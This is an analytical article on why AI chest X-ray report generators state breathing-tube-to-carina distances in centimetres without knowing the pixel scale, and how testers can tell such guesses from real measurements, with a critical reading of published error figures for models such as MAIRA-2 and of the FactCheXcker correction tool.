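√(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 cm

The table applies this to a distance of 4 cm, taking one standard deviation of each cue as σ.

| Source of the scale | σ | Error from scale alone | With 0.5 cm localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pixel spacing | 0% | 0 cm | 0.50 cm |
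| Windpipe length | 9% | 0.36 cm | 0.62 cm |
| Worked example | 10% | 0.40 cm | 0.64 cm |
| Windpipe width, on CT | 16% | 0.65 cm | 0.82 cm |
| Windpipe width, men, on X-ray | 22% | 0.88 cm | 1.02 cm |

The 0.5 cm figure is slightly too low. Most of the errors that Chen and colleagues measured were small, but about 5% exceeded 2 cm, so the spread was wider than the average suggests. However, a model could bring σ below the values in the table by combining several cues, as long as their errors are not all in the same direction.

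These errors matter most near the limits of the safe range. A tube at 2.5 cm is too low by the usual standard, but with σ = 10%, a localisation error of 0.5 cm and normally distributed errors, the estimate would be 3 cm or more about 19% of the time. Most of that risk comes from localisation, since the figure would still be 16% with the correct scale. Scale error matters more at the upper limit because it grows with distance. A tube at 7.5 cm would appear within range about 29% of the time without the scale, compared with 16% when the scale is known.

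### What "cannot be correct" means

A model that made good use of anatomy could often estimate the distance to within a centimetre, and it would sometimes match the radiologist's figure exactly. Bannur and colleagues' statement that MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini could not plausibly predict the correct distance is therefore too strong if read literally. But such a model could not measure the distance, or recognise the patients for whom its assumptions about size were wrong. Nothing in the image would distinguish a small patient with a tube at 2.7 cm from a larger one with a tube at 3.2 cm.

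Without the scale, a model could defensibly estimate a distance as "roughly 3 to 4 cm, judging from the size of the spine", but "3.7 cm" implies a measurement to the nearest millimetre, which the model can't support. A model can also write a distance without using any of these cues, and the next section describes how to tell whether it did.

### The shortcut within one hospital

A model can appear to measure distances from images without scale if all its images come from the same place. Suppose a hospital uses one type of detector and its software resizes every image in the same way, so that each pixel always covers 0.68 mm. A network trained on thousands of these images, labelled with distances, can learn to multiply the distance in pixels by a constant, even though no individual image contains information about scale.

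Some software openly assumes a pixel spacing when the image file doesn't provide one. *BoneAgeTW2* (2026), a system that estimates the maturity of children's bones from X-rays, reads the spacing from DICOM files. For other files, the user can enter a value; if they don't, the program assumes 0.143 mm per pixel. If the true spacing were 0.160 mm, every length calculated with that default would be 11% too short.

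*Magnification of digital hip radiographs differs between clinical workplaces* shows why such constants do not transfer well. At a given workplace, the source, table and detector kept their positions, so a marker at a fixed height above the table had almost the same magnification in every patient. Hip magnification differed between workplaces, although most templates that surgeons lay over the images assume a standard 20%.

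For chest X-rays, suppose a network learned its constant at a hospital whose detector has 0.160 mm pixels, where each resized pixel covers 0.79 mm. At a hospital with the 0.139 mm detector, it would overestimate every distance by 15%. It would place a tube at 3.1 cm, just inside the safe range, when the tube was actually at 2.7 cm. Unlike the random errors in the table above, this error is in the same direction for every patient, and testing more patients at the first hospital would never reveal it.

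The shortcut may sometimes work beyond one hospital, because the scale of a resized image depends only on the physical width of the original, and many hospitals use detectors of the standard size. It fails when staff crop the image. If they crop a 35.4 cm wide image to 30 cm, each resized pixel covers 0.58 mm, and a network that still assumed 0.68 mm would overestimate distances by 18%.

In *Endotracheal Tube Position Assessment on Chest Radiographs Using Deep Learning* (2020), Lakhani, Flanders and Gorniak sorted 22,960 X-rays into 12 categories, most of which covered a 1 cm range of distance between the tube and the carina, and trained a network to predict the category from the image. Its predictions were within 1 cm in most cases, and Chen and colleagues cite its average error as 6.9 mm. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a network could reach that accuracy by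 learning a constant, using anatomy as a ruler, or both.

Chen and colleagues started from DICOM files and had their program mark the two points. On 150 X-rays from other hospitals, its average error rose only from 5.5 to 5.7 mm. Such a small increase is expected when the program only finds points in the image and the distance is calculated from the scale in the file. The Nagasaki researchers suggested that each hospital could train their height-predicting network on its own X-rays, according to Medical Dialogues' *Chest X-ray based AI may accurately predict malnutrition risk among bedridden patients*. They gave differences between ethnic groups as the reason, but local training would also let the network learn the local pixel size.

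### Values that need no scale

Some quantities don't change when the whole image is enlarged, so they can be measured without a scale. The best known is the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach*, trained a network to outline the heart and lungs and computed the ratio from the outlines. Radiologists accepted 76.5% of the results for use in reports without adjustment.

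The cardiothoracic ratio compares the widths of shadows, so it depends on how the X-ray was taken. In most portable X-rays, the heart is closer to the source than it is when a patient stands with their chest against the detector, so it looks larger. Radiologists also have to allow for this, whether or not they know the pixel spacing. Squeezing a rectangular image into a square preserves the ratio of two horizontal widths but distorts angles and any comparison of a height with a width.

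The position of a breathing tube can also be described without scale. "Tip in mid trachea" means the tip is about halfway between the top of the windpipe and the carina, which a model can check in pixels. The cadaver study gives mid-trachea as the ideal position for the tip. Half the mean windpipe length in that study is 4.9 cm, close to the 5 cm that Goodman and colleagues recommended in 1976. For the shortest and longest windpipes in the study, the midpoint would lie 3.9 and 6.1 cm above the carina, both within the usual range of 3 to 7 cm. If a model correctly reports a tip in mid trachea, the reader can therefore infer, without a stated distance, that the tube is well placed in almost any adult.

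When the upper windpipe is out of view, the spine can serve as the reference for tube position. In the study of newborns, two readers agreed on which vertebra the carina overlay in 95% of the X-rays where they could see it, most often T4. *AI model developed for endotracheal tube placements in children* describes a target halfway between the upper edge of the first chest vertebra and the lower edge of the third. Identifying the most dangerous misplacement, a tube that has passed the carina into a bronchus, also requires no scale, because it depends only on which side of the carina the tip lies.

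Ratios can also show whether a tube has moved between two X-rays of the same adult, because the vertebrae stay the same size. In the example with two detectors, the gap spans 54.2 pixels in both images, but T4 spans 30.4 pixels in the first and 26.4 in the second. The gap has therefore grown from 1.8 to 2.1 times the height of the vertebra, and the tip has moved up, unless a change in posture or beam angle explains the difference.

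If the tube is in the wrong place, staff need to know how far to move it. The system for children calculates the correct insertion depth using its vertebral target, the distance between the carina and the tip from the X-ray, and the tube's current depth from the patient's record. Without the scale, a model can report that a tube is too low, but it cannot measure how many centimetres to withdraw it.

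## Why models state a number anyway, and how to tell a guess from an estimate

Without a scale, a model could still describe the tube's position in words, such as "tip in mid trachea". Many models write a figure in centimetres instead, because of the reports they learn from and how training scores their output.

### What training rewards

In MIMIC-CXR, radiologists usually give a distance when they mention a breathing tube, but habits differ. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how reporting style affects the scoring of AI-written reports, created alternative versions of existing reports. One example pairs a sentence that places the tip 6.2 cm above the carina with a version that only calls it "appropriately sited". For the vast majority of reports, a verification step rejected the versions with added figures. This is presumably because nobody can work out a distance from the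 words "appropriately sited", but a report-generating model adds the figure anyway.

In the training reports, a number and "cm above the carina" often follow the words "The endotracheal tube terminates", so a model that has just written those words gives digits a high probability. Training scores the model on how much probability it gave to the digit the radiologist wrote. If the input determined the distance, the model could learn to put almost all its probability on the right digit. Without the scale, images that look the same to the model come with different distances, so the best it can do is learn how common each distance is among them.

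As an invented example, take a group of training images that look alike to the model. Their reports give 3 cm in 20% of cases, 4 cm in 40%, 5 cm in 30% and 6 cm in 10%. If qᵢ is the share of each distance and pᵢ is the probability the model gives it, the average training penalty is

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

which is smallest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. With natural logarithms, a model that matches the shares has an average penalty of 1.28. A model that puts 97% on 4 cm and 1% on each of the others has a penalty of 2.78. Training therefore favours a model whose probabilities reflect the full spread of distances.

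That spread disappears when the model writes a report. If the model always picks the most probable token, it reports 4 cm for every image in the group. The reader sees "4 cm" but not its 40% probability. The figure usually looks plausible because most tubes are reasonably well placed. The 4.5 cm that both MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini wrote for a tube at 3.7 cm fits this pattern, although a single case can't prove it.

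A different penalty would not solve the problem. The usual one does not depend on how close a wrong number is, so if the radiologist wrote 4 cm, favouring 5 cm is penalised as heavily as favouring 9 cm. *Beyond Discrete Tokens* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to produce continuous measurements, mainly on ultrasound images. With this method, the standard deviation of the absolute errors for the upper edge of a vertebra in neck X-rays fell from 93.9 to 5.7 pixels. The results are in pixels because the images came from mixed sources without consistent calibration. If such a model had to answer in centimetres without a scale, a penalty on the squared error would push it towards the mean of the possible distances (4.3 cm in the invented example), and a penalty on the absolute error would push it towards the median (4 cm).

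During training, the model can't skip a measurement, because it must assign probabilities to digits wherever a radiologist wrote one. Radiologists normally know the image's scale, so the reports used for training probably contain few sentences such as "the distance cannot be determined." Some scoring rules for finished reports also score a guess higher than an omission.

### The same wording as a measurement

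A model can learn the wording of a measurement without learning any values. In an example from *TransXplainRRG* (2026), both the radiologist's report and the generated one have a placeholder where the number would be. The generated report calls the tube's position appropriate and says the tube ends an unstated number of "cm above the carina". The model had probably seen no actual distances in training.

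When a model fills in the number, the result reads like a radiologist's measurement. Heiman and colleagues give "approximately 4.3 cm above the carina" as typical wording from radiology reports. In a radiologist's report, "approximately" suggests a rounded or slightly uncertain measurement. A model may write it just because it often precedes a distance, so the word doesn't help the reader tell a guess from a measurement.

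Models trained on reports with fewer numbers may write fewer themselves. Sharma and colleagues reproduce one MAIRA-X draft that reads "ETT with tip in good position", and all three radiologists who reviewed it left those words unchanged. The phrase contains no unsupported measurement, but it could still be a guess. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo Clinic data were misplaced, so a model that always wrote "good position" would usually be right. MAIRA-X did worse than the original reports at identifying misplaced devices, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such cases in the training data.

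Heiman and colleagues instead attribute measurement hallucinations mainly to the difficulty of the task, since the model has to recognise the tube, confirm that it is there, locate it and the carina, and calculate the distance. This difficulty surely contributes to the errors, but a model that performed every step perfectly would still only have a distance in pixels. The correction software from Heiman and colleagues supplies both better localisation and the scale from the image files, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

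### What MAIRA-2 wrote without its usual inputs

Bannur and colleagues tested how a slightly earlier version of MAIRA-2 behaves when it lacks information that the radiologist had. They removed two inputs in experiments called ablations, but did not test the pixel spacing.

The first ablation removed the earlier X-ray, its report, and the section of the current report that indicates whether the radiologist consulted earlier studies. Bannur and colleagues then counted how many drafts still made comparisons with an earlier examination, for example by calling a finding "unchanged". The second ablation removed the side view and the section that lists the views taken, and they counted how many drafts still mentioned a side view. The test sets contained 2,181 cases with an earlier study and 1,116 with a side view.

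In each ablation, they removed the inputs either from both training and testing or from testing alone.

| Condition | Drafts that mention a comparison | Drafts that mention a side view |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the inputs | 85.6% | 39.6% |
| Trained with the inputs, tested without them | 38.6% | 5.1% |
| Trained and tested without the inputs | 75.8% | 36.1% |
| Radiologists' reports on the same cases | 91.8% | 35.6% |

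The model that had never received side views mentioned them about as often as radiologists did. The model that had received them in training, but not in the test, mostly stopped mentioning them. Its training data included cases with and without a side view, so it could learn to mention one only when it was provided. The two models also differed in this way on comparisons, but by less.

Bannur and colleagues describe the 75.8% as close to the dataset's background rate of 75%. This is only a rough match, because the background rate depends on which reports one counts and how. The radiologists' rate in the test cases was 91.8%, and elsewhere the paper cites 40% for references to earlier studies in the full MIMIC-CXR collection. The side-view result is easier to interpret.

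When Bannur and colleagues removed the side view from both training and testing but kept the list of views, the model mentioned a side view in 38.2% of drafts. The text still indicated that one existed. They suspect the model relies on such shortcuts in the report text instead of making full use of the additional images.

The third row of the table is the relevant one for distances. MAIRA-2 never receives the pixel spacing, so its reports can't be compared with and without a scale. The ablations make it plausible that such a model states distances about as often as radiologists do, whether or not it can measure them.

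The ablations don't show which distance a model will state. A report either mentions a side view or doesn't, but a distance can take many values, and the ablations did not test whether those values cluster around the centre of the training distribution. Also, a model without the earlier X-ray has little evidence of change, whereas an image without scale still shows the tube, the carina and bones of roughly known size. A model could therefore state distances at the background rate and still base each one on the anatomy.

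The remedy for hallucinated comparisons also doesn't transfer directly to distances. MAIRA-2 could learn to leave out comparisons because radiologists rarely make them when they have no earlier study. But radiologists give distances whether or not the model receives the pixel spacing. Adding the spacing to only some training examples would therefore not teach a model to leave out distances in the others, unless someone also removed the distances from those reports.

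### An early warning from emergency departments

Huang and colleagues had encountered the problem in practice by 2023. They randomly chose 500 overnight chest X-rays of emergency patients, one per patient, taken between January 2022 and January 2023. Each X-ray had a report from a hospital radiologist and one from a remote radiology service, and the researchers' model wrote a third. The model received the current image and the most recent earlier one, if any. Two of six emergency physicians rated each report on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written it.

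The physicians rated the AI reports about as highly as the radiologists' and significantly higher than the remote service's. The researchers then sorted the errors that physicians described in their comments when they gave a rating low enough to indicate a change in treatment. The AI reports had 52 such errors, of which 42 were missed findings and one was a finding that was not there. The other nine, or 17%, gave a real finding the wrong context, such as the wrong severity. Only one of the 36 errors in the radiologists' reports was of that kind.

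Huang and colleagues link the larger share of context errors to the inconsistent tube positions they had noticed in their model, which they had trained without any pixel scale. This is useful early evidence, but weak evidence of how large the problem is, because they didn't count the wrong distances and only 37 of the 500 X-rays showed any support device.

The word "inconsistent" is also ambiguous here. If the model's figures varied from one X-ray to another without tracking the tube's position, the model was not repeating one guess, and something else in the images was influencing the number. Chance probably doesn't explain the variation, because the program used deterministic settings to generate the test reports. If the word means only that the figures disagreed with the images, the model could have been making the same guess each time. Huang and colleagues suggest step-by-step reasoning,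 a second model that checks the output, and training on human feedback as possible improvements, but none of these would supply the missing scale.

### Copying from the previous report

A model that receives the previous report can also copy a distance from it, such as a tip 5.0 cm above the carina. Training will often reward this, because a tube that nobody has moved stays at roughly the same distance. MAIRA-2 has many opportunities to copy, since 64% of its MIMIC-CXR training examples and 89% of the test examples include an earlier study. Bannur and colleagues don't report how often it copies a distance. Copying can't explain the figures that Huang and colleagues saw, because their model received the earlier image but not its report.

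A copied distance may come from a real measurement, which makes it more accurate on average than a constant guess. But it is wrong when the tube has moved, which is when staff most need a correct figure. If the tube has slipped from 5.0 cm to 2.5 cm, a model that copies the old distance will still describe the tube as well placed.

Researchers could detect copying by changing only the distance in the earlier report. In an example from the previous section, the gap spanned 73 pixels in the earlier image and 54.2 in the current one, and the earlier report gave 5.0 cm. If the researchers change this to 6.0 cm, a model that copies will write 6.0 cm. A model that uses the earlier distance to work out the scale will write 6.0 × 54.2/73, or 4.5 cm, instead of 3.7 cm. A model that ignores the earlier distance will not change its answer.

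### Three tests

With the previous report removed, a model could still arrive at a distance in four ways:

- A constant guess gives the same typical value for every image.
- A pixel shortcut multiplies the number of pixels between the tip and the carina by a constant that the model learned in training.
- An anatomical estimate uses the usual size of a vertebra or another structure as a ruler.
- A true measurement multiplies the number of pixels by the pixel spacing in the model's input.

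The draft looks the same in each case, but changing the input should affect the answers differently. The examples below use the image from earlier sections, with a gap of 54.2 pixels, a spacing of 0.68 mm and a distance of 3.7 cm on the detector.

The tester can **re-crop the image**, keeping the central 80% of its width and height and enlarging the result to the original 518 by 518 pixels. The anatomy is now 1.25 times as large in pixels, and the gap spans 67.8 pixels. A shortcut that converts pixels to distance at a fixed scale now gives 4.6 cm. An anatomical estimate doesn't change, because the vertebrae have grown in the same proportion. If the model receives the pixel spacing, the tester must also reduce the stated value from 0.68 to 0.54 mm. Otherwise, a true measurement would rise to 4.6 cm too.

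**One test is to compare images with different tip positions.** The best pair shows one patient, imaged on the same equipment before and after staff moved the tube. If the gap is 1.5 times as long in the second image, it spans 81.3 pixels, and every strategy except the constant guess should give 5.5 cm. Comparing different patients is less informative because their size and the reason for the examination also vary.

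One test is to **double the stated pixel spacing** in the model's input, from 0.68 mm to 1.36 mm, without changing the image. A true measurement doubles to 7.4 cm, while the other three strategies give the same answer as before because they don't use the spacing. The test only makes sense for a model that accepts a spacing value.

The table shows expected results, which come from reasoning about each strategy and not from published trials. The constant guess is 4 cm, as in the invented training example.

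| Strategy | Original image | Anatomy enlarged 1.25 times | Gap 1.5 times as long | Stated spacing doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Pixel shortcut | 3.7 cm | **4.6 cm** | 5.5 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Anatomical estimate | 3.7 cm | 3.7 cm | 5.5 cm | 3.7 cm |
| True measurement | 3.7 cm | 3.7 cm, with the spacing corrected | 5.5 cm | **7.4 cm** |

No single test is enough. For example, a model might multiply the stated pixel spacing by a typical number of pixels without locating the tube. Its answer would double in the third test, as a true measurement would, but it would not change when the tube's tip moved.

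*MedVision* shows that the third test is practical. Its prompts include the pixel size and instructions to estimate the coordinates of the two points before calculating the distance. The model trained on the benchmark writes out these steps, so a tester could also check whether the coordinates stay the same when the stated pixel size changes. Its arithmetic on distances is off by only 1.4% on average, so doubling the stated pixel size should roughly double the answer. If the answer rose by only a third, for example, the model would probably be combining the calculation with typical distances it had learned.

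Mixed strategies are likely in the other tests as well. A model that estimates distance from anatomy has good reason to pull uncertain estimates towards the typical value. If true distances vary with a standard deviation τ and the estimates have an error e, the best weight to give the estimate is

τ² / (τ² + e²)

and the rest goes to the average distance. With τ = 1.5 cm, an assumed value, and the error of 0.64 cm from the previous section, the weight is 0.85. Moving the tip by 2 cm should then change the answer by about 1.7 cm. A change of only 0.2 cm would mean that the model was mostly guessing.

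Cropping removes the edges of the chest and blurs the image slightly, which could change the answer for reasons unrelated to scale. Testing several crop sizes would help, because a model using a pixel shortcut should give distances that increase in proportion to the enlargement. Doubling the spacing can produce an implausible distance that the model then corrects towards the normal range, so testers should also try changes of 10 or 20%. The program should always pick the most probable token during the tests, or random differences between drafts could hide the effect.

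### Why repeated sampling can miss a stable guess

Another way to look for hallucinations is to have the model write several reports on the same image and check whether they agree. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind that needs no access to the model's internal workings. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely to be chosen.

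RadFlag generates one report at a temperature of 0.1, then ten more at a higher temperature. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first report. RadFlag flags a sentence as a likely hallucination if its count falls below a threshold, which was six for MedVersa, one of the two report-generating models in the study.

The invented distribution from the start of this section shows how a guess can pass. At a temperature of 0.1, the model writes 4 cm about 95% of the time, although it gives that distance a probability of only 40%. At 0.5, the higher temperature that Zhang and colleagues used for MedVersa, it writes 4 cm 53% of the time, so about five of the ten samples would repeat the figure. If only exact matches counted as support, RadFlag would flag the sentence slightly more than half the time. With a narrower distribution, nearly all the samples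 would agree and the sentence would pass, even if the model had not used the tube's position.

However, RadFlag also counts a sample as support if it differs only in a detail such as size or location. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid flagging a correct sentence over such a difference, and they cite a case in which the first report correctly placed a breathing tube 2.5 inches from the carina and a sample placed it at 3.5 inches. But 2.5 inches (6.4 cm) is within the usual range of 3 to 7 cm, while 3.5 inches (8.9 cm) is well above it. If the unit should have been centimetres, as is usual in reports, the first figure would be too low and the second within range. Under this rule, all ten samples in the invented example could support the 4 cm sentence, whatever distances they gave.

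When Zhang and colleagues checked sentences against the radiologist's report to decide which were hallucinated, they applied a stricter rule and counted a partial match as a hallucination. A sentence that gives the wrong distance for a tube could therefore count as hallucinated in the evaluation and still receive full support from the samples.

The method is useful for other errors. On MedVersa's reports, it caught 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. It did relatively well on sentences about medical devices, flagging 54 hallucinated ones and only nine factual ones, but it missed another 87 hallucinated ones, if the breakdown's columns are read to match the paper's overall totals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes models are more confident when they are correct. That assumption fails for a model that has learned a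 narrow range of typical distances, because its confidence comes from how little the distances in its training reports vary.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, found a similar weakness with a different method. They also drew ten samples per image, but used software to extract body parts and observations from each sentence and calculated how many reappeared in the samples. With a model called RaDialog, disagreement between samples was a better sign of error than agreement was of accuracy. The least consistent sentence in a report was the least accurate in 82.9% of cases, while the most consistent sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to confidently hallucinated sentences, which are hard to detect with their method.

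Drawing more samples would estimate the model's probabilities for one image more precisely, but it would not show whether the stated distance depends on the tube's position. If the answer stays at 4 cm after the tip has moved by 2 cm, it is a guess, even if every sample agrees.

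## How large the errors are in published models

The most detailed figures come from Heiman and colleagues, who presented the correction software FactCheXcker at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They had 11 models write reports for the 2,288 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set, then compared the breathing tube distances in those reports, before and after correction, with the radiologists' distances. They focused on the breathing tube because it accounts for most of the stated measurements, 78% in the AI-written reports and 61% in the radiologists'.

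Of the 182 tube reports, 45 give no distance. For these, a radiologist marked the tube tip and the carina on the image, and the researchers calculated the distance from the marks.

### How FactCheXcker corrects a report

FactCheXcker works on a finished draft, so it needs no access to the model that wrote it. In one published example, a draft places the tip 6 cm above the carina and the software changes this to about 4 cm. It does so in five steps:

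1. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads the draft and writes a request to measure the distance between the tube and the carina.
2. A language model turns the request into a short Python program, using a fixed set of commands such as "exists", "find" and "distance".
3. The program runs two image networks. One decides whether the X-ray shows a breathing tube at all, and the other, CarinaNet+, returns the coordinates of the tip and the carina.
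4. The "distance" command converts the gap from pixels to centimetres, using the pixel spacing from the image's metadata.
5. A final module puts the new distance into the report, or deletes the mention of the tube if the first network found none.

The final module also updates the assessment of whether the tube is well placed. GPT-4o mini did not reliably classify numbers as above or below a limit, so a fixed rule applies the 3 to 7 cm range. The software only checks tubes that the draft mentions, so it can remove a mention of a tube that isn't there but can't add a tube that the model missed.

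Oliver, Renou and colleagues (2023) developed CarinaNet on X-rays from an intensive care unit on the island of Réunion (*Image augmentation and automated measurement of endotracheal-tube-to-carina distance on chest radiographs*). Heiman and colleagues retrained it as CarinaNet+, using 1,100 intensive care X-rays from 22 other hospitals. On the MIMIC-CXR test images, CarinaNet+'s distances were off by 0.94 cm on average and by 12.15 cm in the worst case.

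### Errors before and after correction

The table lists the mean absolute error (MAE) for each model. The second column gives the share of the 182 tubes that the model's drafts mentioned.

| Model | Tubes found | MAE before | MAE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 5% | 0.65 cm | **1.04 cm** |
| RaDialog | 70% | 0.99 cm | 0.86 cm |
| MedVersa | 72% | 1.07 cm | 0.86 cm |
| MAIRA-2 | 82% | 1.43 cm | 0.99 cm |
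| CheXpertPlus | 76% | 1.44 cm | 0.66 cm |
| RGRG | 84% | 1.58 cm | 0.76 cm |
| CheXagent | 36% | 1.98 cm | 0.68 cm |
| GPT-4V | 22% | 2.35 cm | 0.39 cm |
| LLM-CXR | 53% | 2.41 cm | 0.91 cm |
| VLCI | 12% | 3.50 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Cvt2distilgpt2 | 53% | 3.82 cm | 0.89 cm |
| Average | 51% | 1.93 cm | 0.82 cm |

Correction reduced the error for every model except RadFM. The row labelled GPT-4V describes a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to the model name in the paper's supplement.

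The two highest mean squared errors, 58 cm² for VLCI and 102 cm² for Cvt2distilgpt2, probably come from a few absurd values. VLCI found only about 22 of the tubes, so a single error of about 34 cm, the kind a missing decimal point would produce, could account for most of its average.

Heiman and colleagues also counted how often the error exceeded 1.5 cm. For GPT-4V, correction lowered this share from 77.5% to 22.5%. CheXagent and LLM-CXR were also above 70% before correction. Heiman and colleagues report that all three models were below 20% after correction, which contradicts the 22.5% they give for GPT-4V. On average, correction nearly halved the share.

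A team of radiologists then reviewed 20 cases, which the paper describes as all the failures. In 12 of them, the software had mistaken another tube for the breathing tube. In seven, haziness hid the carina, and in one, the image was rotated.

The paper gives these 20 cases as 1.95% of all measurements, which does not fit the shares of measurements with errors above 1.5 cm. If three of the 11 models started above 70%, the average share was at least 19% before correction, and halving it leaves about 10%. The radiologists may have reviewed 20 different X-rays, each of which appears in the results of several models. If so, 1.95% understates how often the corrected distance was badly wrong.

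### What the percentages mean

The abstract reports an average improvement of 135% in MAE. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so this is not a reduction in the usual sense. Heiman and colleagues divide the decrease by the new error instead of the old one:

(1.93 − 0.82) / 0.82 = 135%

Dividing the drop in error by the old error gives a reduction of about 57%. By the same calculation, the 503% for GPT-4V is a reduction of 83%. These are still large improvements, but a reader who takes 135% as the reduction in error will overestimate the improvement.

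A second figure, 1,024%, is attached to the wrong measure. The text describes it as LLM-CXR's gain in precision, the share of reported tubes that exist, but precision rose from 0.08 to 0.58, or by 625%. The 1,024% refers to a composite score, the MAE divided by the F1 score, which combines how many tubes the model found with how many of its reported tubes were real. LLM-CXR had an F1 score of 0.13, so its MAE of 2.41 cm gave a composite score of 18.54.

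LLM-CXR found about 96 real tubes at a precision of 0.08, so it reported a tube in roughly 1,200 of the 2,288 studies. Removing the false reports improves the composite score even if every remaining distance stays the same.

### Each model has its own set of images

The MAE values also cover different X-rays. The paper describes the calculation in two ways. In the methods section, the calculation includes every study with a reference distance and sets the model's value to 0 if the model gave none. In the results section, it includes only studies where both the model and the radiologist mention a tube.

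RadFM's result rules out the first description. The model missed 95% of the tubes, so counting those as zeros would have put its error near the average distance, about 4 cm. The published 0.65 cm must come from the roughly nine tubes it found. After correction, the average error over those nine rose by 0.39 cm, or 3.5 cm in total, which a single badly placed landmark could cause. RadFM has the lowest error before correction and is the only model whose error rises after it, but both results rest on too few tubes to mean much.

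GPT-4V's drop in average error to 0.39 cm, the most striking in the table, looks just as unreliable. If 22.5% of its corrected distances were off by more than 1.5 cm, the average squared error would be at least 0.225 × 1.5², or 0.51 cm². Heiman and colleagues report 0.16 cm², so the 22.5% and the 0.16 cm² must come from different sets of images. An average error of 0.39 cm with an average squared error of 0.16 cm² also requires nearly all the errors to be about the same size, which would be very unlikely across the 40 or so tubes that GPT-4V found. The 0.39 cm average probably covers only a handful of drafts that stated a distance.

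The 77.5% may include drafts that mention a tube without giving a distance, with the missing distance set to 0. This would explain the high share, but the paper does not confirm it.

Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable than the before-and-after comparison for each model. A model that detects only the clearest tubes is tested on easier images, on which the software probably also does better. The overall averages of 1.93 and 0.82 cm give RadFM's nine or so tubes the same total weight as the 153 that RGRG detected.

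For studies with only a frontal image, Heiman and colleagues also told MAIRA-2 that the X-ray was a PA view, in which the beam enters through the back and the patient usually stands. Most patients with a breathing tube do not stand for their X-rays, so this label was probably wrong for many of them. Nobody has tested whether it changed the distances MAIRA-2 reported.

### How well would a constant guess do?

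An error of 1.43 cm is hard to judge without knowing the lowest error a model could get by writing the same distance every time. The paper doesn't include this baseline, but other work on MIMIC-CXR allows an estimate.

In *Identification and Localization of Endotracheal Tube on Chest Radiographs*, Kara, Akers and Chang (2021) collected 8,848 MIMIC-CXR images that show a breathing tube and extracted the distances from the radiologists' reports. The mean was 4.29 cm and the median was 4.10 cm. The middle half of the distances ranged from 3.00 to 5.30 cm.

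In a bell-shaped distribution, these two quartiles lie 1.35 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation (SD) is therefore about

(5.30 − 3.00) / 1.35 = 1.70 cm

The average distance of a bell-shaped variable from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. A constant guess near the centre would therefore have an MAE of about

0.80 × 1.70 = 1.36 cm

Before correction, eight of the 11 models did worse than this, including MAIRA-2 at 1.43 cm. MedVersa, RaDialog and RadFM did better, but RadFM's result covers very few tubes.

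A model can do worse than a constant guess if its figures vary between images without tracking the tube's position. If it drew each distance at random from the same bell-shaped distribution as the true distances, its MAE would be 2/√π, or 1.13, times the standard deviation. That comes to 1.92 cm, close to the 11-model average of 1.93 cm. The match is partly luck, because the outliers from VLCI and Cvt2distilgpt2 raise the average. Still, a model could make errors of this size using no information from the image except that a tube is present.

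The 1.36 cm is an estimate. The mean is slightly above the median, so the distribution is skewed towards long distances and isn't perfectly bell-shaped. The 182 test studies may also have a wider or narrower spread than the larger sample. MAIRA-2's result is too close to the baseline to call better or worse than guessing, but an error of 2.41 cm is clearly worse.

Comparing median errors doesn't require assuming that the distances follow a bell curve. Half of the distances lie between 3.00 and 5.30 cm, so always guessing 4.1 cm would give a median error between 1.1 and 1.2 cm. Kara and colleagues trained networks to locate the tip and the carina, then converted the result to centimetres. Their median error against the radiologists' reports was 0.66 cm, so on a typical image, measuring with a known scale is more accurate than guessing.

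### Why the tool barely beats the best model without a scale

CarinaNet+ had a mean absolute error of 0.94 cm with the correct pixel spacing, and RaDialog had 0.99 cm without it. The small difference suggests that mean absolute error is not a good test of whether a model measures distance.

This is partly because the tool has trouble finding the landmarks. Oliver and colleagues had two intensive care doctors mark 200 MIMIC-CXR images independently. They disagreed on the tip by only 0.18 cm on average, but on the carina by 0.58 cm and on the distance by 0.60 cm. When one of them marked the same images again ten days later, the distances differed from the first ones by 0.54 cm. Even a perfect tool would therefore show an error of several millimetres against one person's measurements.

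The original CarinaNet was off by 0.89 cm on these images. On the 101 images where its confidence exceeded 0.5, the error was 0.59 cm, about the same as the disagreement between the doctors. FactCheXcker doesn't use the confidence score to decide when to leave a distance unchanged, though Heiman and colleagues suggest this as an improvement.

The table puts these results in order. They come from different sets of images, so small differences between rows mean little.

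| Source of the distance | Scale known? | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Program by Chen and colleagues | Yes | 0.55 cm |
| Two doctors compared with each other | Yes | 0.60 cm |
| Networks by Kara and colleagues | Yes | 0.86 cm |
| CarinaNet | Yes | 0.89 cm |
| CarinaNet+ | Yes | 0.94 cm |
| RaDialog | No | 0.99 cm |
| Constant guess | No | 1.36 cm |
| MAIRA-2 | No | 1.43 cm |
| Random draw from typical distances | No | 1.92 cm |

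The best program's error is only about 0.8 cm lower than that of a constant guess, and CarinaNet+'s is only about 0.4 cm lower. A model's error can fall between those of the best program and a constant guess for several reasons. RaDialog may have estimated the distance from the anatomy, which could in principle bring the error well below 1 cm. It may also have used a pixel shortcut, because it learned from MIMIC-CXR and the test images come from the same hospital. Or the tubes it found may have varied less in position. If their distances had a standard deviation of 1.24 cm instead of 1.70 cm, a constant guess would have an error of 0.99 cm.

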